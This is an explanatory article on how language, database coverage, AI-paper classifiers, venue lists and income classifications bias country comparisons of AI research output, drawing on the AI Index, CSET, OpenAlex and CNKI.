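# Language, venue and cost biases in country comparisons of AI research output

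## What a country count of AI research measures, and why it is doubted

Comparisons of how much artificial intelligence (AI) research different countries do mostly rely on bibliometric counts. The analyst chooses a database of scholarly publications, finds the AI papers in it, and credits each paper to the countries where its authors work. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes one widely used count. In 2024, the latest year with data, Sub-Saharan Africa had 0.83% of the world's AI publications, Latin America and the Caribbean 1.21%, the Middle East and North Africa 4.27%, North America 8.18%, South Asia 8.25%, Europe and Central Asia 13.52%, and East Asia and the Pacific 26.42%. The other 37.33% had no known country. The world total was about 258,000, so Sub-Saharan Africa's share was a little over 2,100 papers.

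The Stanford team cautions that its count covers English-language publications, that volume does not measure quality, and that indexed databases do not include all research. It publishes results only for regions and a few large producers, but promises figures for every country in an online tool by the end of 2026. Until then, readers who want figures for Kenya or Bolivia must request them from the team or rely on a regional figure.

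Policy researchers use these numbers despite the doubts. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that most countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America have too little say in how the world governs AI. In making that argument, they cite figures from earlier editions on China's share of research articles and the concentration of patents.

Journalists also use these counts, and with less care. In April 2026 the Kenyan technology site Techweez published *Glaring Expertise Gap* (Sakwa K, 2026), which reported that 0.83% of all AI publications between 2013 and 2024 came from Sub-Saharan Africa. That figure is the share for 2024 alone, because the Stanford chart plots a separate share for each year and labels only the last. Sakwa K reads the same chart correctly a few paragraphs later, dating East Asia and the Pacific's 26.42% to 2024 and noting a fall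 from 35% in 2022. The error may be small, since the share for the whole period could be close to the 2024 share. It matters more that the article doesn't mention that the count covers only English-language publications or that some papers have no known country. The article still tells governments drafting AI policies in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria that the region needs much more AI research. The region may well need more, but a count like this is not enough to establish that.

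### The claim in the International AI Safety Report

Doubts about such counts appear in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks by 96 experts, with advisers from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Section 2.3.2 covers the "AI R&D divide", the unequal distribution of AI research and development between countries and regions. According to this section, nobody has good data on the full scope of the divide, because metrics often measure output in top journals and conferences, "which are all published in English". The report also states that visa restrictions and financial burdens often keep qualified researchers, particularly those from low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), from attending major conferences or publishing in costly journals.

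Neither sentence has a reference, though the rest of the section has plenty. Bengio cites sources for where elite researchers work, which companies buy the most powerful AI chips, and how fast training costs have grown. All of that evidence concerns the resources for research, which poorer countries have less of. The section only asserts that counts overlook research these countries have done, or that borders and fees keep good work out of the venues that are counted. These claims may still be right. Many people in the field would recognise them from experience, which is perhaps why the section cites no source for them.

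Part of this criticism can be checked against the AI Index. The complaint about language applies, since the Stanford team describes the count as English-language. The complaint about top venues applies to other rankings that count only leading venues, but the AI Index has no such restriction. Its 2024 total includes roughly 124,000 journal papers, 62,000 conference papers and 62,500 items from preprint servers, where authors post work before or without peer review.

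Bengio's sentence about visas concerns researchers who cannot attend a conference, whereas a bibliometric count records papers regardless of who attended. A visa refusal lowers a country's count only if the paper loses its place in the proceedings as a result, or if researchers who expect a refusal submit their work elsewhere or not at all. How often either happens is an empirical question, and the rate may differ a good deal between conferences that accept remote talks and those that require a speaker in person.

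Chinasa Okolo, who belonged to the 2025 report's writing group, states with Raji in the 2026 chapter that most of the countries they study remain underrepresented at the leading AI conferences. For this claim, the chapter cites Okolo's own earlier work. Underrepresentation alone does not identify a cause, because closed borders, high fees or a shortage of research would each produce it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does not repeat the passage with better sources. It narrows the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its contents no longer list a section on the R&D divide. Only labour markets and human autonomy remain under "systemic risks". The report still covers unequal use of AI, with adoption above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The editors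 give the change of scope as their reason for leaving subjects out, and nothing in the report suggests that they had come to think the claim false.

### From research done to research counted

A piece of research can drop out at any of seven steps before it reaches the statistics, and knowing these steps helps in testing the claim.

| Step | How research can drop out | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
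| Written | Nobody has the time, or the English, to turn results into a paper | Capacity gap or participation barrier |
| Submitted | Authors avoid a venue whose fees or visa rules they cannot meet | Participation barrier |
| Accepted | Reviewers reject the paper for its language and not its substance | Participation barrier |
| Published | Authors withdraw because they cannot pay or travel | Participation barrier |
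| Indexed | The database does not cover the journal | Coverage error |
| Recognised as AI | The software that picks out AI papers misses it | Coverage error |
| Assigned to a country | The record lacks the author's institution | Coverage error |

Rejection on the merits is missing from the table on purpose. Someone who counts papers at selective venues wants weak papers to drop out.

A little arithmetic shows why the steps matter for comparisons. Let *R* be the amount of research that a country's researchers do, and let *q*₁ to *q*₇ be the fractions that survive each step. The count is then

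*N* = *R* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₇

The ratio of two countries' counts equals the ratio of their research only if the products of their seven fractions are the same. Large losses don't distort the comparison if both countries lose the same share overall. But differences that would not look alarming at any single step can compound into a large one. If two countries do the same amount of research and one keeps 10% less than the other at every step (an invented figure), its count will be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the other's.

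Bibliometric counts understate some research from rich countries as well as poor ones. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Some of the most expensive research in the United States therefore never becomes a full paper.

### Coverage errors, participation barriers and capacity gaps

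Much of the confusion in country comparisons of AI research comes from treating the three terms in the table's right-hand column as if they meant the same thing.

A coverage error is published research that the count omits or records wrongly. The AI Index's data on open-source AI projects is a clear example. It comes from GitHub, an American code-sharing site, while many Chinese developers use domestic platforms such as Gitee and GitCode. The AI Index acknowledges this and says that China's share (11% of the AI projects with some following in 2025) is probably too low as a result. Earlier editions also located Chinese projects by internet address, which misplaced those whose developers connected through servers abroad. The missing and misplaced projects are public, so better data would correct the count without developers changing what they do.

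A participation barrier is a rule or cost that stops finished or feasible research from reaching the venues that are counted. *The Future of Software Engineering Conferences* (2026), a paper written from New Zealand, puts early registration for that field's main conference and a two-day side event at about NZ$2,220, with flights to the United States often above NZ$3,000. It adds that strict visa rules in North America and Europe may discourage or even prevent attendance by researchers who are not citizens or permanent residents of the country they live in, many of them students. This example comes from outside AI and from a rich country, so it can't show how large the effect is for LMICs, but it does show that the barrier can exist where universities and laboratories are good. In *Future of Software Engineering Research* (2026), a survey, one participant recalled seeing more researchers from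 developing countries at conferences during the pandemic, a trend that has since ended. This is only one person's recollection, but if the pattern holds more widely, it suggests that access changed, since the research capacity of those countries could hardly have risen and fallen so fast. Better databases would not lower such barriers, but conference organisers, publishers and immigration authorities could.

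A capacity gap is a real difference in how much research gets done. In November 2024 a top AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000, according to Bengio, and developers typically use thousands of them or more to train a leading model. A thousand chips at the lower price cost $20 million, before electricity or salaries. A university that cannot pay this does not do the experiment, so there would be no paper to count even if the database were perfect, conferences were free and borders were open. Closing this gap takes money, equipment and training.

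The categories overlap, especially over money. A group that cannot pay a journal's publication charge faces a participation barrier, but the same lack of money may also have limited its capacity to run experiments. A rough test is to ask what would happen if the obstacle were removed. The problem is coverage if the paper is already public and only the database lacks it, participation if a waived fee or a granted visa would bring a paper into the venue, and capacity if there would still be nothing to submit.

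A government that mistakes a gap in database coverage for a lack of research capacity may set up research programmes that duplicate work its own universities publish in Portuguese or Indonesian. The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make and rather more comfortable. A government that blames the database for a low count when the lack of capacity is real may leave its laboratories without the computers they need.

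### Who the low- and middle-income countries are

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups each July by gross national income (GNI) per person in the previous calendar year, converted to dollars by a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), low income currently means $1,175 or less, lower-middle income $1,176 to $4,635, upper-middle income $4,636 to $14,375, and high income anything above that. "LMICs" covers the first three groups, which include about 130 economies based on the country list in ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy kept by an American accreditor of pharmacy schools. On that list, Burundi is low income, India is lower-middle and Brazil is upper-middle.

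So is China. China Daily's *A road out of middle-income trap* (2026) puts its 2025 GNI per person at $14,230, which is $145 below the high-income threshold. World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) confirms that six economies rose a class in July 2026 and that none of them entered the top group, so China stays an upper-middle-income country until at least the end of June 2027. In *High-income status seen around corner* (Zhou and Ouyang, 2026), a director at an official Chinese research institute expects China to cross the threshold within one to two years.

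The Stanford HAI count makes it hard to describe the divide as one between rich countries and LMICs, because China, the largest single producer of AI papers, is an LMIC. China has 17.76% of the 2024 publications and India 7.55%, about 25% together. The United States has 7.29% and Europe 11.05%, about 18% together.

An average also hides the problem. If the 25% from China and India is divided among all 130 or so LMICs, on the assumption that the others published nothing, the average LMIC has 0.19% of the world's AI papers, or about 500 a year. The 48 economies of Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly all of them LMICs, average 0.017% each, or around 45 papers. Even though the assumption makes the LMIC average as low as it can be, that average is still more than ten times the African one. It is a poor guide to the output of China, Burundi or most countries in between.

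Regional shares are no substitute, because the World Bank's regions mix economies of all income levels. East Asia and the Pacific includes Japan, South Korea and Australia, all high-income, and China alone supplies about two thirds of the region's papers. India supplies roughly nine tenths of South Asia's, which leaves well under 1% of the world total for the other countries of the region. (These fractions are approximate, since the Stanford team draws countries and regions in separate charts with slightly different remainders.)

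Countries also change income class for reasons that have nothing to do with research, and sometimes little to do with income. Jordan moved up in 2026 largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than previously estimated. Togo moved up mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, according to the World Bank. When China becomes a high-income country, the LMIC group's share of the world's AI publications will fall by more than 17 percentage points on a single day in July, and a chart that doesn't account for the reclassification will make research in the developing world appear to collapse.

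Anyone who uses the groups should therefore choose one dated list and apply it to every year in the comparison. That list should come directly from the World Bank, because ACPE's copy has July 2026 in its title but still shows the old classes for Viet Nam, the Philippines and the other four countries that moved up. China and India should be reported separately. For the remaining countries, a median is safer than a mean, because a few larger producers, including Brazil, could distort the mean in the same way, though to a lesser extent.

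## Choosing the database and finding AI papers in every language

The list of a country's AI papers depends on the database the analyst searches and the test they use to identify AI papers.

### Selective and inclusive databases

For decades most counts of research came from two commercial databases. Web of Science began in 1963 as a citation index of 613 journals (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*). Its editors still select journals, partly by how often other journals cite them. The publisher Elsevier launched Scopus in 2004, covering more journals, including more in languages other than English. Both databases favour established journals and charge subscriptions that many universities in poorer countries cannot afford.

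OpenAlex, the free database that the AI Index uses, includes any work it can find a usable record for, regardless of how often the work is cited. Many of its records come from Crossref, where publishers register their articles, and from an academic database that Microsoft closed in 2021. In November 2025, OpenAlex held 271 million works, plus another 192 million with poorer records that users can choose to include.

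The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, combines several databases into its Merged Academic Corpus. Its public data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), publishes country counts from this corpus. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus contains more than 280 million articles from five sources, including OpenAlex. Licences with commercial suppliers prevent CSET from releasing the whole corpus, so outsiders can only partly check the counts.

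National and regional databases include much of the research that international ones leave out. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the largest in China. SciELO, which began in Brazil, covers open-access journals from Latin America and a few other countries. African Journals Online hosts journals published in Africa.

| Database | How material gets in | Languages | Main risk in a country comparison |
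|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Editors select journals | About 96% English | Holds few local journals in other languages |
| Scopus | A board of academics reviews journals | Mostly English | Much the same, to a lesser degree |
| OpenAlex | Automatic collection from publishers, repositories and websites | About 68% English | Faulty records, and gaps that change from year to year |
| Merged Academic Corpus | CSET merges five sources | Many, but AI papers need an English title or abstract | Has lost many Chinese journals |
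| CNKI | Collects journals, theses and proceedings in China | Mainly Chinese | Covers one country, and foreign access can change |
| SciELO | Committees in member countries select journals | Mainly Portuguese, Spanish and English | Covers member countries only |
| African Journals Online | Accepts journals published in Africa | Mainly English, some French | Lacks African papers in foreign journals |

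A selective database has cleaner records. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (Mongeon, Hare and colleagues, 2025) compares the Web of Science and OpenAlex records of 6.6 million publications from 2021 to 2023. OpenAlex lists over 300,000 of them as articles or reviews, while Web of Science lists them as something else, such as editorials or book reviews. The researchers checked 645 of these by hand and found that OpenAlex was wrong about 603. Borrego and Urbano searched OpenAlex for titles containing "new editor in chief" and got 1,751 results, about three quarters of them filed as articles. A country whose journals print many such notices will look more productive in OpenAlex than it is.

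A selective database also makes it easier to follow a country over time, since its list of journals changes slowly. An inclusive database can gain or lose a supplier of records in a year or two, as happened with China.

The argument for using the more inclusive database is that analysts can remove unwanted items, such as editorials, but can't recover papers that the database left out. The choice also affects country rankings. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) report that Indonesia was among the ten most productive countries for 2022 in OpenAlex, but not in other datasets. Wealthier countries can benefit too. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier comparison, which found that switching from Web of Science to OpenAlex adds a great deal of research from both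 Brazil and the United States, and much less from China and many European countries.

For comparisons that include LMICs, the inclusive database is the better place to start, provided the analyst cleans the records and explains how. The analyst can still choose to count only some of them. The open edition of the Leiden Ranking of universities, for example, uses OpenAlex but keeps only English-language articles and reviews in a core set of international journals, and its results are close to those of the edition based on Web of Science. A chart labelled "based on OpenAlex" may therefore leave out local journals.

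Adding a single national database risks skewing a country comparison. Adding only CNKI, for example, corrects the count for China but leaves the counts for Brazil, Indonesia and Senegal uncorrected. A comparison should either include national databases for all the countries that have them or report their counts in a separate column.

### What tests of coverage have found

Céspedes and colleagues ran the most thorough test of languages in OpenAlex. They sampled 6,836 articles published between 2000 and 2020 in three rounds: up to 50 in each of the 55 languages that OpenAlex recognises, then 285 in each of the 11 most common, then another 1,000 labelled as English. Fourteen people looked up the full texts and were able to identify the language of 5,747 articles. The team then weighted the results by each language's share of the database.

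By their estimate, OpenAlex had the wrong language for 14.7% of its articles. OpenAlex labeled 75% of them as English, but the corrected figure was 68%. (Web of Science labeled 96% of its articles as English.) The correction nearly tripled the number of articles in Russian and nearly doubled the number in Chinese. About 5.5 million Chinese-language articles had been labeled as English.

These errors arise because OpenAlex detects a paper's language from the abstract, or from the title if there is no abstract, and never from the article itself. Most papers in other languages also have an English title and abstract, and if OpenAlex picks up the English version, the label is wrong. For Spanish and Portuguese, more than 90% of labels were correct, which Céspedes and colleagues attribute to good records from SciELO and similar Latin American libraries. This suggests that other regions could make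 their research visible with a modest investment in local infrastructure, without changing the language they publish in.

Mongeon and colleagues found far less disagreement, with Web of Science and OpenAlex giving different language labels to only 0.6% of the articles and reviews compared. Their sample contained only publications that both databases hold, and over 99% of those are in English. Both results can be right if the errors are concentrated in the local journals that Web of Science leaves out, which are the journals that matter most here. OpenAlex has since improved its labels, so the figures from Céspedes and colleagues, which describe the database in 2024, are probably too high now.

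Wrong language labels don't affect a count that accepts every language, but they distort one limited to papers marked as English. Such a count includes many papers in other languages that have English abstracts, and the share of these papers varies by country. Zheng and colleagues sampled 1,000 works labelled as English from each of Indonesia, France and South Korea, spread over five years between 2000 and 2023, and read the full texts they could get. A relatively high share of the Indonesian works were in another language, compared with few of the French and South Korean ones. An "English-language" count from OpenAlex therefore includes part of Indonesia's literature in Indonesian.

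The South Korean result is hard to reconcile with Céspedes and colleagues' estimate that 3.6 million articles in Korean were labelled as English. The discrepancy may arise because Zheng and colleagues could only sample works with a recorded South Korean institution, and records from local journals often lack one.

There is less evidence on African journals. Alonso-Alvarez and van Eck compared the three main databases. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the results, OpenAlex covers more African publications than Web of Science or Scopus but has less complete information on institutions, references and funding. The missing institution data could offset part of the gain in coverage, because a paper with no recorded institution cannot be counted for Ghana even if it is in the database. Comparing databases also cannot reveal papers missing from all of them, although the overlap between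 two databases can be used to estimate how many there are.

These tests all cover research in general. Coverage of AI papers may be better, since many go to international conferences and preprint servers, or it may be worse for applied work in local journals. Anyone who needs the figure for one country could get a rough estimate in a few days by looking up every paper on the publication lists of two or three university departments.

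### How software picks out AI papers

CSET uses software to identify which of the 271 million records are about AI, because there are too many for people to read. It trains the software on arXiv, a preprint server where authors tag their papers by subject and volunteer editors correct the tags. The procedure has four steps.

1. CSET collects arXiv papers with tags for AI and related subjects, such as computer vision and robotics, as positive examples. Papers without those tags serve as negative ones.
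2. It trains a language model called SPECTER to predict the tags from the title and abstract.
3. It runs the trained model on every article in the Merged Academic Corpus that dates from 2010 or later and has an English title or abstract.
4. It adds the AI tag to any article that the model has marked as computer vision, language processing or robotics but not as AI.

*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) tested a version of this model on arXiv papers that it had not seen in training. Of the papers the model marked as AI, 89% had an AI tag (its precision), and it found 87% of the papers that had one (its recall). Among papers from leading AI conferences, recall was 81%. The papers it missed included a study of sales on an anonymous online marketplace, which many readers would not call AI.

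These two numbers determine how far a country's count is off. If a country has *T* AI papers in the database, and the model has recall *r* and precision *p* on them, it finds *rT* of the real ones. Those are a fraction *p* of everything it marks, so the count is

*N* = *T* × *r* / *p*

With the figures from arXiv, *N* = 0.87/0.89 × *T*, or 98% of the true number, because the papers that the model misses and the ones it wrongly includes nearly cancel out. But if recall were only 60% (a hypothetical figure) for one country's papers, with the same precision, that country's count would be 67% of the true number. It would appear to do almost a third less AI research than an equally productive country with the usual recall.

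It is unknown whether recall differs that much. The tests used arXiv papers, 99% of which have an English title or abstract, and papers from top conferences. Neither set resembles the papers in a Brazilian agricultural journal or a Nigerian medical journal. A useful test would take a few hundred papers from each of several LMICs, have people who read each paper's language decide whether it is about AI, and compare their decisions with the model's.

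The CSET model can classify a Brazilian paper written in Portuguese, such as one on detecting coffee leaf rust with a neural network, only if its title or abstract is in English. The model treats the paper like any other if it has an English abstract, but has perhaps a dozen words to work from if only the title is in English. CSET could translate the missing titles and abstracts first, but ETO describes the cost of translating all of them as prohibitive.

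Papers from rich countries can also be listed with only a title. Half the articles in the Merged Academic Corpus have no abstract. OpenAlex lacks one for 40% of its standard records, partly because some large publishers do not pass abstracts on to Crossref. Borrego and Urbano cite a study of 2023 and 2024 in which Elsevier and IEEE, an engineering society that publishes a great deal of AI research, had deposited none. Papers with no English text at all are a problem specific to countries that publish in other languages. Most papers in other languages have an English abstract, so the loss may be small in many of these countries. An analyst with access to the records can measure it by counting the papers with neither an English title nor an English abstract.

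The AI Index uses a different tool, the CSO Classifier, which matches the words of a paper to an English-language catalogue of computer science topics. It can therefore match little in a Portuguese abstract except terms such as "machine learning", which Brazilian authors often leave in English.

The two methods differ more in their coverage of applied work. CSET's model covers papers from every field, so the study of coffee rust can qualify even in an agronomy journal, as long as its title or abstract makes the method clear. The CSO Classifier works within computer science, so it will probably miss papers that the database files under agriculture or medicine.

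A definition of AI confined to computer science may well understate LMICs' share of AI research, because researchers without much computing power may tend to apply existing methods to local problems. This is a guess, however, and the same definition also excludes medical AI from teaching hospitals in Boston and London. One piece of evidence suggests that the effect is limited. Draux's *Research on artificial intelligence*, an analysis for the research-data company Digital Science, defined AI by six fields, including applied ones such as bioinformatics, and most developing regions still produced under 5% of the world's AI research.

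### What the definition does to country rankings

Estimates of the world's AI papers in 2024 differ by a factor of almost sixteen. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) gives 60,000, and the AI Index gives 258,000. By the definition used in a white paper described in Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), China alone published 273,900, more than the AI Index's total for the whole world. The white paper puts China's share at 29%, which implies about 944,000 papers worldwide.

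Estimates of a country's share of AI publications can differ widely even when they use the same database. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses OpenAlex, as the AI Index does, and puts China's share at nearly 36% in 2025. The AI Index puts it at 17.76% in 2024. Part of the gap arises because the AI Index keeps papers with no known country in the total, and part because the two sources have different rules for sharing credit, so the definition of AI cannot explain all of it.

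Schoeberl and colleagues isolated the effect of the definition by applying four methods of identifying AI papers to the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. The first method searched for 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords. The second used subject categories that software assigns to papers, and the third used the model trained on arXiv. The fourth grouped papers that cite one another and counted a whole group as AI if most of its papers were.

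| Method | AI papers found | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% |
| Subject categories | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% |
| Model trained on arXiv | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% |
| Citation groups | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% |

China ranks first and the United States second in every row, but China's share ranges from 2.7 to 3.4 times the American share, depending on the method. The four methods produce fairly similar totals from largely different sets of papers. Of the five million papers identified by at least one method, only 595,000 (about 12%) were identified by all four.

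When two countries have similar shares, the definition of AI can change their order. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, compared China's and the United States' shares of the most cited 1% of AI articles. With CSET's definition, China overtook the United States in 2018. It did so in 2017 in computer vision and in 2019 in robotics, but had not done so in language processing by the end of the data. The US-based Allen Institute for AI had projected that China would take the lead in AI as a whole in 2025. Murdick and colleagues attribute the seven-year difference to the definition of AI together with the methods for finding a paper's country and ranking citations, so the definition alone accounts for at most seven years.

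Neither comparison has results for any LMIC except China, and this gap matters because the choice of method affects small countries more. If methods disagree about most papers, a country with 45 AI papers a year could gain or lose a dozen depending on the method, enough to move it several places in a ranking. Running two definitions side by side takes little extra work, and if two countries change places when the definition changes, the data do not show which one ranks higher.

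### China with and without papers in Chinese

China is the best-documented case of a count leaving out a national literature. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences published about 997,300 citable articles in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, part of Web of Science. An analyst who used only that index would miss the larger part of the country's output.

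Two simple searches suggest that Scopus also misses much of China's AI research. Around 2020, a search for "machine learning" in Scopus returned 4,365 articles with a Chinese affiliation, and a search for the Chinese term in CNKI returned 10,733 results. If nothing appeared in both, Scopus held 29% of the total. This is a rough measure because CNKI contains theses and conference papers as well as journal articles, and a single search term picks up passing mentions in both databases.

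CSET added CNKI to its corpus to deal with this problem. Its brief *Counting AI Research*, by Daniel Chou, compared the trends with and without CNKI, and CSET concluded that China's lead in AI research output is greater than many English-language sources suggest. In a related CSET analysis, seven universities with close ties to the defence industry had 3,781 AI publications in CNKI in 2018 and 3,802 outside it, so a count without CNKI would have missed about half their work. For China's security forces, 93% of published AI research was in Chinese. These institutions are unusual and have their own reasons to publish at home, so the share for an ordinary university could be much lower.

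OpenAlex is no substitute for CNKI. Zhang and colleagues searched OpenAlex by ISSN for the 1,987 journals on Peking University Library's list of core Chinese journals and found 734, or 37%. For those 734 journals, OpenAlex had 1.5 million articles, 24% of the 6.5 million held by Wanfang Data, a Chinese supplier that employs one of the researchers. If the missing journals published about as much as the others, OpenAlex held around 9% of the articles in core Chinese journals. In industrial technology, the category in which Chinese libraries put computing, OpenAlex had 34% of the journals and 27% of the articles in the journals it had.

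This low coverage was also unsteady, which makes it harder to manage. In OpenAlex, China's output of papers labelled as English rose to match that of the United States in 2011, then fell steeply until 2016. Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years. Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that OpenAlex had placed foreign institutions in China by mistake and later corrected the error. They found 301 institutions listed as Chinese that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016. They checked the 50 largest, and all were in China.

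The evidence supported the second explanation, a change of sources. Between 2003 and 2011, about 60% to 70% of China's papers in this set had come to OpenAlex from CNKI. By 2016 almost none did. When the researchers removed all CNKI papers, the rise and fall disappeared. They also read a sample of CNKI papers labelled as English and found that 99% were in Chinese. Tighter restrictions on foreign access to CNKI may have stopped the automatic collection, although Zheng and colleagues had no access to the systems involved and call their evidence circumstantial. They suggest leaving out CNKI papers, which an analyst can recognise by their web addresses. This gives a consistent series for China but excludes most of its research in Chinese.

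Access became harder again in the 2020s. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* recounts that China's internet regulator announced a security review of CNKI in June 2022. From 1 April 2023, foreign users could no longer download several types of material, including dissertations, conference proceedings and patents, according to the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). East View, CNKI's American distributor, later announced in an update to its *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) that theses and conference proceedings were available again by April 2024. This helped readers but did not restore the bulk records needed to count papers. ETO states that it and many other organisations outside China can no longer access the sources that used to supply its corpus with Chinese journals.

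The effect seems to be visible in CSET's numbers. In the 2023 comparison, when the corpus included CNKI, China had 38% of the AI papers since 2010 identified by the model trained on arXiv, and the United States had 14%. For 2019 to 2024, without CNKI, ETO counts 459,932 English-language AI articles from China (25%) and 261,681 from the United States (still 14%). China's real share probably did not fall, since nearly every other source shows it rising.

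The loss of Chinese journals could account for the drop. Of the AI papers that the model found in 2023, 19% had a title or abstract in Chinese as well as one in English. If all of these came from China and all disappeared, China's share would fall from 38% to 23% (19 of the remaining 81 points), close to the 25% that ETO reports. The comparison isn't controlled, because the periods differ, CSET changed other sources too, and the 2023 study included only papers with at least one citation link to another paper. Still, a reader who saw only the two charts might attribute the 13-point drop to Chinese government policy.

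The descriptions that accompany such charts are sometimes out of date. Our World in Data, a widely used statistics site, publishes CSET's country counts on its page *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026). In mid-April 2026, the page described them as "English- and Chinese-language scholarly publications" and had data for 2015 to 2023. By the end of the month, after an update on 27 April, it had data for 2016 to 2024 and a new description, which says that the data "only covers articles with an English-language title or abstract". The page also no longer lists books and theses among the publications included.

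The old description may have been out of date for some time before that, because in October 2025 CSET's documentation already described the AI model as limited to English titles and abstracts. Anyone who downloaded the series before the change should not combine the two versions, for example by joining the old figures for 2015 to the new ones for 2024.

### How far the Chinese case applies to smaller countries

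Very few countries resemble China in having thousands of journals in their own language, universities that long rewarded publishing in them, and a national database that foreigners cannot freely copy. Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria have none of these to a comparable extent, and most of their researchers publish in English, so an English-only filter removes little of their work. Their papers go uncounted mainly when the database omits a local English-language journal or when a paper's record is incomplete.

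Indonesia and Brazil fall in between. Web of Science has almost no articles in Indonesian, but the language accounts for over 1% of the articles in OpenAlex, more than Russian or Italian before the labels are corrected. Brazil has a large literature in Portuguese, but SciELO makes its records easy to collect, and English abstracts are common. The loss could be larger in French-speaking Africa than in Kenya, because French papers without an English abstract face the same obstacle as Portuguese ones and have no regional library on the scale of SciELO.

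The Chinese figures at least indicate how much of the gap between regions language could explain. In the searches for "machine learning", Scopus and CNKI together had about 3.5 times as many results as Scopus alone. If the same ratio applied to Sub-Saharan Africa, which is very unlikely, its 2,100 or so AI papers in 2024 would become about 7,400, and its share of the world total would rise from 0.83% to 2.8%. North America, with less than a third of the population, would still have about 8%. Missing languages and journals could therefore make the gap look much wider than it is, but they could not explain all of it.

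Correcting only China's count would make Africa look worse. If an analyst added a hypothetical but not unreasonable 100,000 Chinese-language papers to the AI Index's total for 2024, Sub-Saharan Africa's share would fall from 0.83% to 0.60%, even though its number of papers stayed the same. For small producers, the number of papers is safer to follow than the share, especially in years when a database gains or loses a national source.

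## Counting only top conferences or highly cited papers

Many analysts compare countries using only AI papers from a few selective conferences, or only the most cited papers. They do this because a plain count gives a routine paper in an obscure journal the same weight as a discovery that changes the field. Paper counts are also easy to inflate. When a university pays or promotes staff by the number of papers they publish, they have a reason to split one result into three papers, or to choose journals that accept almost everything. Both practices raise the country's count without adding any research.

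Analysts treat both top-conference papers and highly cited papers as measures of quality, but the two can give different results for the same year. A CSET brief on American and Chinese AI research used both to test the complaint that China publishes a great deal but has few original ideas. In 2010 China produced half as many papers as the United States among the most cited 5%, and by 2019, the last year of the data, the two countries were level. At 13 top conferences, though, China had 31% of the papers in 2019 and the United States had 51%.

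### How the lists are drawn up

The website *Computer Science Rankings* (CSRankings) ranks university departments by their papers at selective conferences. Its operators argue that professors already try to publish at these conferences, and that the ranking is hard to game because getting papers accepted is hard. They also say citations are easy to manipulate.

According to CSRankings' *FAQ*, the operators chose the conferences after consulting faculty at a range of institutions and surveying the community. They include a research area only if at least 50 "R1" institutions, the American universities with the most research activity, have published at its top conferences in the past ten years. Universities in other countries, such as India or Brazil, don't count toward the 50. In *Some shortcomings of CSRankings*, Fournier-Viger objects to this rule and to the exclusion of journals, which matter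 more than conferences in several countries.

The list's cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), a blog post by a computer security researcher, complained that the site allowed three conferences per field, which left no credit for papers at NDSS, a well-known security conference. The site now lists NDSS, but separately from the original three.

The China Computer Federation, a professional society, sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. Some of its revisions are trivial, such as adding new conference names to the sixth edition (China Computer Federation, 2024). A seventh edition followed in March 2026 and is available on a personal website (NeverGpDzy, *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition*, 2026). Class A includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences, according to a page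 of deadlines for students (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*).

Chinese universities build their own rules on this list. For AI, Peking University's *北京大学智能学科推荐重要期刊和会议列表* recommends everything in classes A and B plus some extra journals, several of them in psychology. Tsinghua University uses a separate list from 2019, the *TH CPL*, for student degree requirements. It drew up the list from scholars' opinions and database statistics.

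Graduation and promotion rules influence where people submit. A doctoral student in Beijing who needs a paper at a listed conference to graduate will aim for NeurIPS. A lecturer in a country where promotion depends on journal articles has much less reason to, even with equally good results. These incentives may explain part of the difference between countries' paper counts at top venues.

Political disputes can quickly change researchers' incentives to submit to a conference. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS said that they could not accept submissions from institutions under certain US sanctions. The China Association for Science and Technology responded that it would not recognise papers from that year's conference in applications for its projects (Yicai Global, 2026). The China Computer Federation ranks NeurIPS in its highest class, but it urged its members not to submit, according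 to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). NeurIPS clarified its policy on 27 March, according to The Transmitter. If many Chinese researchers still stayed away, China's share of NeurIPS 2026 papers will fall for reasons unrelated to its research.

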